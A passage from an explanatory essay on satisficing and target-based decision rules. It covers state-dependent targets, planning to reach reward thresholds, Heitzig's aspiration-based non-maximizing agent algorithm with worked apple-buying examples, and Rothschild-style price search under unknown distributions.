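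The agent could escape the problem by adopting 60 and 40 as separate targets and scoring each state against its own. A result of 50 in the rich state would then count as a failure, and the agent would have no reason to settle for it. However, a high result in one state could no longer make up for a shortfall in the other. A plan that yields 100 in the rich state and 39 in the poor one averages 69.5 but scores only 0.5, while a plan that yields 60 and 40 scores 1.

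Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, consider an agent with at least three states that matter to it, whose preferences are continuous and always favour a higher result. They prove that such preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising its chance of beating a target that may depend on the state. If the preferences also satisfy a stronger condition, which requires trade-offs between outcomes to be consistent from one state to another, the target can be independent of the state and the result is ordinary expected utility. The theorem doesn't cover the inflation example, because that example has only two states and its known targets make the investor indifferent between 9% and 10% in H. But the sum still shows why maximising the chance of beating a state-dependent target satisfies the principle, since if two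 plans do the same thing in L, their terms for L are equal and cancel.

The investor can leave her plan alone only if two conditions hold. First, the state must be outside her control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and treats the length of her life as a state of the world. Savage's theory rules this out, because smoking affects how long she will live. Similarly, if the investor's purchases could lower inflation, she might raise her score by bringing about the state with the easier target.

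The other condition is that what she does in one state must not affect her options or results in another. Suppose the probability of L is 0.6, and a broker will supply portfolio A in L only to clients who he correctly predicts would also hold A in H. If she plans to hold A in H, her chance of success is 0.6, because she fails in H but can have A in L. If she plans to hold B in H, her chance is 0.4. So before she knows the state, she should plan to hold A in both. If inflation then turns out to be high, A is certain to fail and B is certain to succeed, so she will want to abandon her plan. Because her options in L depend on what she would do in H, she again needs resolve to keep to the plan, as in the toxin puzzle.

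### Targets that adapt to the option

People often raise their sights when something promising comes along and lower them when their prospects are poor. One might expect this to upset any orderly ranking of options, since each option would face a target of its own. Bordley and LiCalzi identify a case where it makes no difference. Let *T*\* be the original target, independent of the options, and let the adapted target *T* satisfy

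*g*(*T*) = *a* · *g*(*X*) + (1 − *a*) · *g*(*T*\*),

where *g* is an increasing function and *a* is below 1. The result meets the adapted target when *g*(*X*) is at least as great as the right-hand side. Subtracting *a* · *g*(*X*) from both sides leaves (1 − *a*) · *g*(*X*) ≥ (1 − *a*) · *g*(*T*\*). Since 1 − *a* is positive, we can divide by it and find that *X* meets *T* exactly when it meets *T*\*.

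For instance, suppose *g* leaves numbers unchanged, *a* is ½ and the original target is 5. A result of 9 raises the target to 7 but still meets it, and a result of 3 lowers the target to 4 but still misses it. The target moves only halfway towards the result, so all the choices are the same as under the original target. If *a* were 1, the target would equal the result and every option would succeed.

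The equation requires the target to adapt to the result that occurs. An agent whose target adapts to an option's expected result can choose badly. Suppose the agent moves its target halfway from 5 to the option's average result. It must choose between a certain 6 and a gamble that pays 20 or 6 with equal probability. The certain 6 faces a target of 5.5 and always meets it. The gamble averages 13, so it faces a target of 9 and meets it only half the time. The agent takes the certain 6, although the gamble never pays less and may pay 20. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) note that targets which vary with the option can make the agent violate expected utility theory. They see some merit in this because such models predict much of what people do in experiments, but that is not a reason to design a rule this way.

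In another of Bordley and LiCalzi's examples, the average target drifts over time by random steps, so the agent is less sure of its target the further ahead it looks. They warn that revising the estimate of the target as news arrives is likely to make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time. But the agent can still follow a plan made in advance if it can't influence the revisions. It treats each possible revision as a state and decides beforehand what it would do in each, and the sum then separates as it does for inflation.

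### Is it still satisficing?

One way to read the equivalence between targets and utilities is as a guarantee that a rule with a target for each state inherits the consistency of expected utility. A designer can specify such a rule without inventing a utility function. The target also gives the utility numbers a meaning, since *U*(*x*) is the probability that *x* turns out to be good enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) are cautious about this advantage. They suggest that the target could be the value of staying out of the decision, a ruin threshold that the agent knows only imperfectly, or what it would be fair for someone in the agent's position to expect, but they find none of these interpretations completely convincing.

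On a less favourable view, the rule is consistent only because it no longer satisfices. Simon wanted to spare the chooser from ranking every option, whereas Bordley and LiCalzi keep what they call the optimising principle and require the agent to find the option with the highest score. An agent with a target may not have modest aims. If its target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, it maximises its expected result over that range. Abbas and Matheson (2005), in *Normative target-based decision making*, construct a target, the "aspiration equivalent", so that the resulting choices agree with expected-utility maximisation.

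The second view is right about Simon's procedure, but whether the agent's ambition is unlimited depends on the targets. The investor gains nothing in H from a return above 8%, so apart from the tie-break in favour of more money, she has no reason to pursue one. More generally, utility is flat above the highest target the agent thinks possible. An agent below its target has no such restraint, like the one that would give up a certain 60 for a slim chance of 80. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes investors who maximise their chance of reaching a fixed amount as following an essentially all-or-nothing strategy.

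An investor who tries to restore satisficing by accepting any plan with an overall chance of success of at least, say, 0.5 can end up below that threshold if she applies it again after learning the state. Holding A in both states qualifies at first, because A fails in H and always succeeds in L. But if the state turns out to be L, she would then accept an option that succeeds only half the time, which would lower the plan's overall chance to 0.25. To avoid this, she could require a chance of at least 0.5 within each state. Any plan that meets this requirement in every state also meets it overall, and she can stop looking in each state as soon as she finds an option that qualifies. If some state offers no such option, though, she has no acceptable plan.

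## Aspirations carried forward through a sequence of decisions

The investor made one decision in each state, so her targets didn't need to depend on earlier results. When an agent makes many decisions and only the total counts, its next target should depend on how well it has done so far. The simplest contingent rule is to subtract what the agent has earned from the total it wants. An agent that wants 10 and has already earned 4 aims for 6 from the remaining decisions. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the agent also divides the remainder by γ at each step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses an equivalent record, the agent's "stock", which grows with each reward while the remaining aspiration shrinks.

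Under this rule the remaining aspiration changes after every result, but the target for the total stays fixed. The agent is therefore a special case of the earlier agent that judged whole histories, with the same target for every history. It never wants to abandon its plan, and any fee it pays a trader counts against the total it is trying to reach.

### Two plays left

Suppose an agent has two plays left in a game (the numbers are invented). A safe play earns 1 point for certain. A risky play earns 3 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The agent maximises its chance of reaching a fixed total, so its choice depends only on how many more points it needs and how many plays remain.

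| Points still needed | Best chance with one play left | Best chance with two plays left | Best first play of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | safe |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | risky |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | either |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0.09 | risky |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | either |

The agent fills in the column for one play first and uses it to calculate the next. If it needs 2, two safe plays are certain to succeed. If it needs 3, a safe first play leaves it needing 2 from a single play, which gives it a chance of 0.3. By gambling first it gets two attempts, and its chance is

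0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

A maximiser of expected points would never gamble, because the risky play yields only 0.9 points on average. If the agent needs 7 points, every action has zero chance of reaching that total, so the agent is indifferent between them, like the agent with the frozen threshold of 80. Subtraction accounts for past results but not for what is still achievable.

McMillen and Veloso (2007) generalized this way of planning in *Thresholded Rewards*. Their planner adds the time left and the reward so far to the description of each situation. It scores only the final situations, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and works backwards from those scores.

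Their example is a highly simplified game of robot soccer with 120 time steps. At each step the team chooses one of three plays. The balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of scoring. The offensive play gives the team a 25% chance and its opponents 50%, and the defensive play gives them 1% and 2%. The balanced play has the best expected goal difference, and a team that always uses it wins 44.2% of its games and loses the same share. The optimal policy uses the offensive play when the team is well behind and the defensive play when it is well ahead, and the gap required for either shrinks as time runs out. With this policy the team wins about 50% of its games and loses 35%, even though the offensive and defensive plays both have a negative expected goal difference.

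McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random versions of the game in which the opponents were more likely to score than the team, whatever the team did. Policies that maximised goal difference had an average final value of −0.07, so the team lost more often than it won. Policies that planned for the final result averaged 0.20. The method treats the opponents as a fixed part of the environment, but an opponent who noticed that the team always attacks when behind could prepare for it.

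### The cost of planning for a chance

The agent must keep track of its earnings. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) gives an example with two steps and a target of 0. The first step yields 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that yields 1 or −2 with equal probability. If it settles on either option in advance, it reaches the target half the time. If it takes the 0 after a gain and gambles after a loss, it succeeds with probability 0.75. Once the agent knows its earnings, its present situation and the time, nothing else about the past helps. Randomising doesn't help either, because a randomised policy's chance of success is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does as well as the average or better.

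Xu and Mannor also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a set of items, each with a value and a weight, is worth at least *V* and weighs at most *W*. Xu and Mannor turn this into a game in which the agent considers the items one by one. Skipping an item earns nothing. Taking an item of value *v* and weight *w* earns *v*, but the agent survives with probability 1/2<sup>*w*</sup> and otherwise suffers a loss too large to make up. The chance of surviving a whole selection is 1/2 raised to its total weight. So a policy with a chance of at least 1/2<sup>*W*</sup> of earning *V* exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

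This result is awkward for satisficing, which was meant to save the chooser this kind of work. Xu and Mannor prove that it is hard to determine whether any policy has a good enough chance of a good enough total, and a satisficer has to answer that question even without looking for the best policy.

The difficulty depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *K*, the running total can take only a limited number of values, and Xu and Mannor's algorithm runs in time polynomial in *K*. Soccer scores change by one goal at a time, so McMillen and Veloso could solve their game exactly. When rewards aren't whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round them to a grid. The resulting policy reaches *V* at least as often as any policy could reach a slightly higher target, and a finer grid narrows the gap but takes more computation.

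An agent can also save effort by ignoring the target until near the end. McMillen and Veloso tried a "lazy" agent that maximises its expected goal difference until the last *k* steps and only then plans for the result. With *k* at 80, it needed 19,200 combinations, against 43,200 for the exact method, and had an average final value of 0.161 against 0.170. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) includes the return still needed in the agent's description of its situation, so that standard learning algorithms can be used on the problem without an exact plan. The paper applies this to a driver who wants the best chance of arriving on time rather than the shortest average journey.

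### Aiming for an average

All these agents maximise a probability. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid maximising altogether. Its agents receive a target value or range for some quantity, such as global warming of between zero and two degrees. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes the basic version, which Heitzig developed with Simon Dima and Simon Fischer. In this version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number, so a policy that maximises the total fails unless that number is the maximum.

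Subtraction doesn't work for such a goal. Suppose an agent wants an expected total of 10. Its first action yields 15 or 1 with equal probability. After the 15 the episode ends, and after the 1 the agent can add anything from 0 to 9. If it subtracts the 1 from 10, it aims for 9 more and gets it, but its expected total is then ½ × 15 + ½ × 10 = 12.5. To average 10, it would have to add only 4 after the 1, for a total of 5. The right target after the 1 therefore depends on what would have happened in the other branch. The same was true for the agent that planned for 60 in the rich state and 40 in the poor one.

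Heitzig's algorithm accounts for the other branches by comparing the aspiration with what is feasible. The agent has a finite world model in which no state can occur twice. The model lists the possible states, the actions in each, the probabilities of what follows, and the expected contribution of each step to the total.

1. Before acting, the agent works backwards through the model to find the lowest and highest expected total it could still collect from each state *s*. These are *V*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) and *V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*), the ends of the state's feasibility interval. It finds a similar interval for each action *a*, from *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*s*, *a*) to *Q*<sub>max</sub>(*s*, *a*).
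2. In state *s* with aspiration *E*, it gives each action an aspiration of its own. This is *E* if *E* lies in the action's interval, and otherwise the nearer end of the interval. Heitzig calls this clipping.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is at most *E* and another whose aspiration is at least *E*. Two such actions always exist if *E* is feasible, though both may be the same action.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average *E*.
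5. It acts and sees which state follows.
6. It works out how far up the action's interval the action's aspiration lay, as a fraction λ, and adopts the level that lies equally far up the new state's interval. This is the rescaling step.

In the example above, the first action's interval runs from 8 to 12.5, so an aspiration of 10 lies 4/9 of the way up. After the 1, the agent's new aspiration is 4/9 of the way from 0 to 9, which is 4, and it ends with the required 5.

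The algorithm also determines how to split the average target of 50 between the rich and poor states, which the 60/40 example left open. The feasible averages run from 0 to 70, so 50 is 5/7 of the way up. Applying that fraction to each state gives targets of about 71 out of 100 in the rich state and 29 out of 40 in the poor one. These targets are further apart than 60 and 40, but each is the same fraction of its state's maximum.

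### Shopping for apples

Heitzig's running example is a household robot that buys apples. The household eats about 21 apples a week and likes to have 5 in reserve, so if *x* are left, it asks for 21 + (5 − *x*). This rule is also contingent, because the request depends on the observed stock of apples. Over many weeks, lucky and unlucky trips roughly cancel out, so the household can accept a target that the robot meets only on average.

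On one trip the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus or stay at home. Walking always succeeds. The bus reaches the market with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6.

| State or action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration after clipping 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 to 6 | – |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
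| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The interval for the bus comes from multiplying 3 and 6 by 2/3. Since 2.5 lies inside it, the robot can take the bus without randomising. The aspiration is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, it adopts the level a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus fails, the only feasible level is 0. The two possible aspirations average

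2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

At the market the robot buys 6 apples with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4, an average of 3.75. Subtraction would have left its aspiration at 2.5, since it had bought nothing on the way. It would then have bought 3 apples, the closest it could get to that, and averaged only 2.

The robot could also have chosen to walk with probability 5/6 and stay at home with probability 1/6. With these probabilities, the aspirations for the two actions, 3 and 0, also average 2.5. The robot buys 3 apples if it walks, so this plan never yields 6. It leaves the household with no apples one time in six, compared with one time in three for the bus. The algorithm permits both plans.

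### Why the average comes out right

Heitzig proves that if the world model is correct and the first aspiration is feasible, the expected total equals that aspiration. The proof works backwards from the final states. Nothing more can happen there, so the only feasible aspiration is 0, and the agent meets it.

Now take an earlier state and assume that the agent meets its aspiration on average from every state that could follow. Suppose it has chosen action *a*. Write P(*s*′) for the probability that state *s*′ follows and δ(*s*′) for what the step then adds to the total. Because of the rescaling, the expected total from here on is

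Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′) × [δ(*s*′) + (1 − λ) *V*<sub>min</sub>(*s*′) + λ *V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*′)].

The average of δ(*s*′) + *V*<sub>min</sub>(*s*′) is *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*s*, *a*) by definition, and likewise for the maximum. The sum is therefore

(1 − λ) *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*s*, *a*) + λ *Q*<sub>max</sub>(*s*, *a*),

which is the action's aspiration, because that is how the agent calculated λ. The random choice in step 4 makes the two actions' aspirations average the state's aspiration, so the agent meets that on average too. Repeating the argument leads back to the first state.

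The same calculation shows that results so far plus the remaining aspiration form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The sum begins at the first aspiration and ends at the actual total, and on average it doesn't change in between. On one lucky trip it goes from 2.5 to 3.75 when the bus arrives and then to 6 at the till. (Learned reward functions can have a similar property, which matters when an agent can influence what it learns.)

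Because the aspiration is a martingale, its expected change is always zero, so it can't swing between 40 and 80 on a schedule the agent knows. Those predictable swings are what let the trader profit in the earlier example. The trader's notice would also have had no effect here, because the aspiration changes only with news about what is achievable, and the notice left the feasibility intervals unchanged.

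A trader can still take money from this agent, but only up to a limit. Suppose the quantity is money after fees, the agent has an asset worth 50 on average, its aspiration is 40, and its world model includes the trader's offers. The agent will end with 40 on average whatever happens, so the trader can expect to gain at most 10. But because the agent must average exactly 40, it has to get rid of the 10 somehow. An exact target therefore suits apples or temperatures better than money, since the owner presumably wants more money.

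### Will the agent still want 3.75?

At the market, the robot aims for 3.75 apples although the household asked for 2.5, because the extra apples make up for the days when the bus fails. Buying 3 might seem better, since that is the nearest it can get to the request, but if it always did so, the average would drop to 2. The agent in the rich state could have made the same mistake.

The robot doesn't need willpower to stick to its plan, because the aspiration it carries is its only goal. Dima and colleagues formally describe such agents as policies with a memory, in which the agent stores its current aspiration and chooses actions based on it. At the market the memory contains 3.75, which has replaced the original 2.5. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, that an agent has no reason to follow a plan it would no longer adopt, therefore doesn't arise for the robot. It does arise for the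 household, which may wonder why a robot that has reached the market should buy extra apples because the bus could have failed.

The robot doesn't strictly need the memory. Dima and colleagues use a known result that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy with the same expected totals. Here it would be "take the bus, and at the market buy 6 apples a quarter of the time". But carrying the aspiration lets the agent work out each choice when it gets there, and change which actions it uses without losing the guarantee.

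The household needs a memory if it insists on acceptable prospects at every stage. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that maximise reward but must keep their expected future cost within a limit after every history that can occur. If the limit applied only at the start, low early costs could offset high later ones, and a good branch could offset a terrible one. In their example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then always arrives at the same third state, where it can earn 1 at a cost of 1. The expected future cost must be 0 from one starting state but may be 1 from the other. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward half the time, while one that forgets can never take it.

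Gan and Mandal's solution is close to Heitzig's. The agent has a target pair, an expected reward and an expected cost, and after each step it replaces this with another pair that it can still achieve within the cost limits. They show that the target is all the agent needs to remember about its history. They also prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time if tiny violations of the limits are allowed, whereas finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. However, their agent still takes as much reward as the cost limits allow.

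### A guarantee that allows extremes

The theorem does not restrict how the agent achieves its average. The robot could meet its aspiration of 2.5 by tossing a weighted coin in the morning, buying 6 apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise staying at home. In general, an agent can reach any feasible average by choosing at random between the policy that maximises the total and the policy that minimises it. Heitzig points out that an agent that had to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state, and measured success by mean temperature, might choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect with carefully calculated probabilities.

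Clipping avoids some of this. Suppose the robot can buy one apple or none on each of two days and wants one in total. Both actions on the first day allow an expected total of 1, so clipping keeps the aspiration at 1 after either one, and the robot ends with exactly one apple. If the robot rescaled the aspiration to each action's interval, it would toss a coin on both days and end with either no apples or two half the time.

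But an aspiration outside an action's interval is moved to one end of it, and if the agent takes that action, it must maximise or minimise from then on. The robot that walks to the market has to minimise, though this only means buying the smaller pack. Heitzig suggests calculating the intervals from two moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones. The agent can then aim only for averages between those two, but it never has to imitate a maximiser.

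Heitzig hopes to add safety by using the remaining freedom in step 3, where the agent can pick almost any pair of actions. His first attempts show that this isn't simple. A robot has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat at most 6 a day. If it avoids aspirations near the ends of their intervals, it picks 6 apples on the first day, 6 on the second and 2 on the third, then none after that. If it avoids large daily harvests instead, it does nothing for four days and then has to pick 2, 6 and 6. Both measures are meant to discourage extreme actions, but the robot still works at full capacity for two days under either one, because neither accounts for more than one step ahead.

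Dima and colleagues propose measures that do look ahead. These include how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, which they call its disordering potential, and how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. They advise making the agent more likely to choose actions that score well, rather than strictly minimising any of these measures, since a safety measure may be as badly specified as any other objective.

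The user can give the agent even more freedom by supplying an interval, say between 2 and 3 apples, instead of a single number. If the interval reaches up to the highest feasible total, the agent begins as an ordinary satisficer. But Dima and colleagues note that the interval often shrinks relative to what is feasible as the agent carries it forward. Its upper end may then fall below the maximum, so an agent that could have maximised at the start may no longer be allowed to.

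### Several criteria at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most a euro each. The numbers of apples and oranges and the money spent are three criteria, and the aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations of their values. This set must be convex, meaning that any average of acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

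With several criteria, the combinations of expected totals that the agent can achieve may form a shape with many corners, so the agent works with a simpler shape inside it. For *d* criteria, it takes *d* + 1 reference policies and uses their expected totals as corners. This gives a line segment for one criterion, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. The interval in the apple example is a line segment of this kind, and its ends are the expected totals of the minimising and maximising policies.

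To carry a single point forward, the agent keeps the point's position relative to the corners, just as it kept the fraction λ. If it moved every point of a set this way, some of the new sets could be larger than the original, and their average could extend beyond it. So the agent moves only the set's centre this way and draws a copy of the original shape around the new centre. If the copy doesn't fit into the new state's triangle or tetrahedron, the agent shrinks it until it does. Copies of one convex shape average out to that shape, and shrinking them keeps the average inside it.

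To choose an action, the agent first picks a candidate freely, perhaps using a safety measure. It then picks one candidate in the direction of each corner to compensate for any error the free choice would cause. Finally, it assigns probabilities to these candidates, giving the free choice the highest probability that keeps the expected totals within the aspiration. The computation for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and only polynomially with the number of criteria. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long the search for suitable reference policies takes, but in their experiments with random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of criteria.

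The criteria can also be events. If reaching a good final state counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the expected total is the probability of success, so a user can ask for a success rate of at least 90% and an accident rate of at most 1%. This requires the final state to show whether the event has happened. If the event is "the total reached *V*", every state has to include the running total, and with large numbers there may be far too many states to work through. This is why the approach doesn't contradict Xu and Mannor's hardness result.

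### Learning, and what the theorem leaves out

Heitzig's project began with trial-and-error learning rather than planning. In 2023 an intern he supervised adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience to estimate the total each action will lead to. One version always aimed for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the estimated total of its worst action to that of its best, but its results were hard to predict. In a simple two-step example, the expected total is 20λ², so aiming halfway at each step yields a quarter of the maximum.

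The intern then tried rescaling, which worked less well than subtraction, although it has a stronger theoretical basis. A maximiser only needs to know which action is best, so its estimates can all be too low as long as they are in the right order. Rescaling depends on the values of the estimates, which were badly wrong early in training. In two of the test environments, rescaling caught up with subtraction when the agent had a million training steps to improve its estimates, but results in a simple grid world remained poor. Partly because of these problems, Heitzig switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary experiments in which learning seemed viable for a single criterion.

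The five posts in Heitzig's sequence all date from 2024, and his more recent work takes another direction. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describe AI systems that favour actions which leave people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals. For such a system, more of the objective is better, and no level counts as enough. It limits its ambition instead by pursuing the objective "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best.

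The planning algorithm's most important limit is that it assumes the world model is correct. If the bus really reaches the market only one time in three, the robot will still aim for 3.75 apples when it arrives, and it will average 1.25 instead of 2.5. The guarantee covers bad luck that the model allows for, but not errors in the model itself.

Suppose the robot walks to the market with an aspiration of 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and finds that it can now buy as many as 12. It could keep the 4.5, or it could rescale and aim for 7.5, halfway between 3 and 12. The theorem supports neither choice, because the robot's earlier calculations gave this outcome no probability. If the model had given the larger market a probability of one half, the interval for walking would have been 3 to 9, with 4.5 a quarter of the way up. The robot would then have aimed a quarter of the way up at either market,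 for 3.75 at the small one and 5.25 at the large one, which average 4.5. A designer can make the model treat a discovery as a chance outcome in this way, but only by listing the possibility beforehand and giving it the right probability, which is often impossible when the agent has to learn an unknown environment while acting in it.

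## A searcher who does not know the range of offers

A buyer looking for a low price has to learn about prices while shopping. Each quote takes time or money to get, and a buyer who has seen only one or two may not know whether lower prices exist. Economists began with an easier problem, in which the buyer knows the distribution of prices but not which shop charges what, and the best rule is to accept the first price at or below a fixed threshold.

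### When the buyer knows the distribution

Suppose a buyer needs one item, each quote costs *c*, and *F*(*p*) is the probability that a shop charges *p* or less. Her reservation price *R* is the highest price she will accept. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, gives the equation that defines it:

*c* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*R*</sup> *F*(*p*) d*p*.

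The right-hand side is the expected saving from one more quote for a buyer who can already buy the item for *R*. If she can buy it for less than *R*, another quote would cost more than it would save on average, so she should buy.

For example, suppose prices are spread evenly between 100 and 200, and each quote costs 2. The reservation price is then 120. One shop in five charges less than that, by 10 on average, so another quote saves 2 on average, which is what it costs. The buyer needs five quotes on average, which cost 10, and pays an average price of 110. Her expected total is 120, the same as her reservation price, because at that price she is indifferent between buying and starting again.

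The threshold stays at 120 however many quotes she rejects, because a searcher who turns down an offer is in the same position as one who has just begun (McMillan and Rothschild 1994, *Search*). If quotes cost 8 instead of 2, the threshold would be 140. If quotes still cost 2 but prices ranged from 50 to 250, with the same average of 150, it would fall to about 78, because a wider spread makes it more worthwhile to hold out for a bargain.

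The buyer sets her threshold by optimising, then takes the first offer that meets it, as a satisficer would. Artinger and colleagues point out that optimal search rules often have this form.

The rule depends on her being right about the distribution. If prices actually lie between 130 and 230, a buyer who holds out for 120 will never buy. Rothschild thought it absurd to suppose that consumers know these distributions, since economists know little about them except that they vary widely between markets.

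### Accepting 3 but refusing 2

If the buyer doesn't know the distribution of prices, each quote is both an offer and evidence about other prices. Rothschild describes the buyer's policy by an acceptance set, the set of prices at which she will buy. He found that this set sometimes contains a price but not every lower price.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. The buyer thinks the market is equally likely to be expensive, with every shop charging 3, or cheap, with half the shops charging 1 and half charging 2. Each quote costs 0.1. If the first quote is 3, she knows the market is expensive and no shop will charge less, so she buys. If it is 2, she knows the market is cheap and another quote has an even chance of saving her 1, so she keeps looking until she finds a price of 1. This takes two more quotes on average, so her expected further cost is 1.2, including the purchase price.

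| Policy | Expected total in a cheap market | Expected total in a dear market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any price | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.35 |
| Accept 2 or less | 1.6 | never buys | – |
| Accept only 1 | 1.2 | never buys | – |
| Accept 1 or 3, refuse 2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.15 |

The last policy sets the highest acceptable price at 3 after a quote of 3 and at 1 after a quote of 1 or 2. Accepting 3 but rejecting 2 looks inconsistent only if one ignores what the searcher learns from each quote. The only fixed threshold that guarantees a purchase is 3, which costs more on average than this policy in a cheap market and at least as much in an expensive one.

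A trader can't profit by buying the item that she refused at 2 and offering it to her at 3. Once she has seen a price of 2, she knows that the market is cheap and won't pay more than 1.2. A money pump would need her to refuse 2 and accept 3 with the same information, which she never does. She also doesn't need willpower to follow her policy. After a quote of 2, she would rather keep searching and spend an expected 1.2 than pay 2, and after a quote of 3, she would rather pay 3 than keep searching and spend an expected 3.1.

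This can happen even when buyers' beliefs aren't peculiar. Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014), in *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search*, find it in a model where sellers choose their prices strategically. Two firms have the same production cost, which they know and their customers don't. Petrol stations are the standard example, because the wholesale price of oil affects all of them. When uncertainty about costs is large, a customer who sees a middling price can infer that costs are low, since a firm with high costs wouldn't charge so little. The other firm may well be cheaper, so she keeps searching. At a higher price she can't rule out high costs, and she sometimes buys. For some parameter values, customers are therefore more likely to buy at a higher price than at a lower one.

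### When a simple threshold returns

Rothschild proved that the acceptance set always has a simple cutoff if the buyer's initial beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution. Such a buyer acts as if she had already seen a few imaginary quotes at each possible price. She adds each real quote to the count and takes each price's share of the total as its probability. A quote of 2 therefore makes further quotes of 2 seem more likely and every other price less likely. Unlike the buyer in the example, she can't take it as evidence that a price of 1 is common.

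Suppose that she starts with one imaginary quote at each of 1, 2 and 3, that real quotes cost 0.55, and that she can return to an earlier shop. If her first quote is 3, she gives 1 and 2 a probability of ¼ each, so another quote saves her

¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 0.75

on average, and she continues. After a second 3 the expected saving is 0.6, and she continues again. After a third it is 0.5, and she buys. She would have accepted 2 at any point. The highest price she accepts thus rises from 2 to 3, which for a buyer means that her aspirations have fallen.

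Rothschild found that acceptance sets generally grow in this way as buyers become discouraged, even without Dirichlet beliefs. In his model there is also some number of searches after which a buyer will accept any price, whatever she has seen.

Later researchers have looked for broader conditions, usually for a searcher who wants a high value, such as a good job, and can always go back to the best offer so far. Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, call a search problem monotone if no observation can increase the expected improvement from one more search. In a monotone problem, the searcher should stop as soon as this improvement is no greater than the cost of searching. She doesn't need to plan further ahead, because a search that isn't worthwhile now will never become worthwhile.

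A new offer affects the expected improvement in two ways. It may raise the best offer so far, which leaves less room for improvement, and it may make the searcher more or less optimistic about future offers. In Lehrer and Li's counterexample, the possible values run from 1 to 4. The searcher has an offer of 1 and thinks two markets are possible. She is 90% confident that she is in the worse one, where good offers are rare. She then finds a 2, which is far more common in the better market. Her confidence that she is in the worse market drops to 37.5%, and the expected improvement from another search rises from about 0.30 to 0.38. The better offer makes her more ambitious, as the quote of 2 did in the price example.

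Lehrer and Li show that seeing less can restore a simple cutoff. In their model the searcher learns the exact value of a new offer only if it beats her best so far. Otherwise she learns only that it doesn't, like a job applicant who receives a rejection without an explanation. They assume two possible distributions that cross once, meaning that results up to some value are at least as likely under the worse distribution and results above it are more likely under the better one. A failure to improve then always makes her more pessimistic. Only a high offer can make her more optimistic, and that offer also raises her best so far. The problem is monotone if and only if, for every belief, every best offer *y* and every better offer *x* above the crossing point,

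Σ<sub>*z* = *y*</sub><sup>*x* − 1</sup> P(*X* > *z*) ≥ (α − α′) · Δ(*x*).

The left-hand side is the amount by which *x* reduces the room for improvement. On the right, α and α′ are the probabilities of the worse distribution before and after seeing *x*, and Δ(*x*) is the extra value of another search under the better distribution for someone who has *x*.

In one of their examples, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have equal probability under the worse distribution and probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 under the better one. Suppose the searcher considers the distributions equally likely and has an offer of 2. Finding a 3 lowers the expected gain from another draw by 0.6 because the searcher now has a better offer. It also makes the better distribution more likely, but this raises the expected gain by less than 0.01, so the condition holds easily.

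Suppose she already has a 3, with the same even odds, and the next offer is also 3. Before that offer, the expected improvement from another search was 0.325. If she sees the 3, the expected improvement rises to about 0.332, because a 3 is slightly more common under the better distribution and her best offer hasn't changed. If she learns only that the offer was no better than 3, it falls to about 0.317. If a search costs 0.33, a searcher who sees every offer could therefore find another search unprofitable at first, then profitable after an offer that didn't improve on her best.

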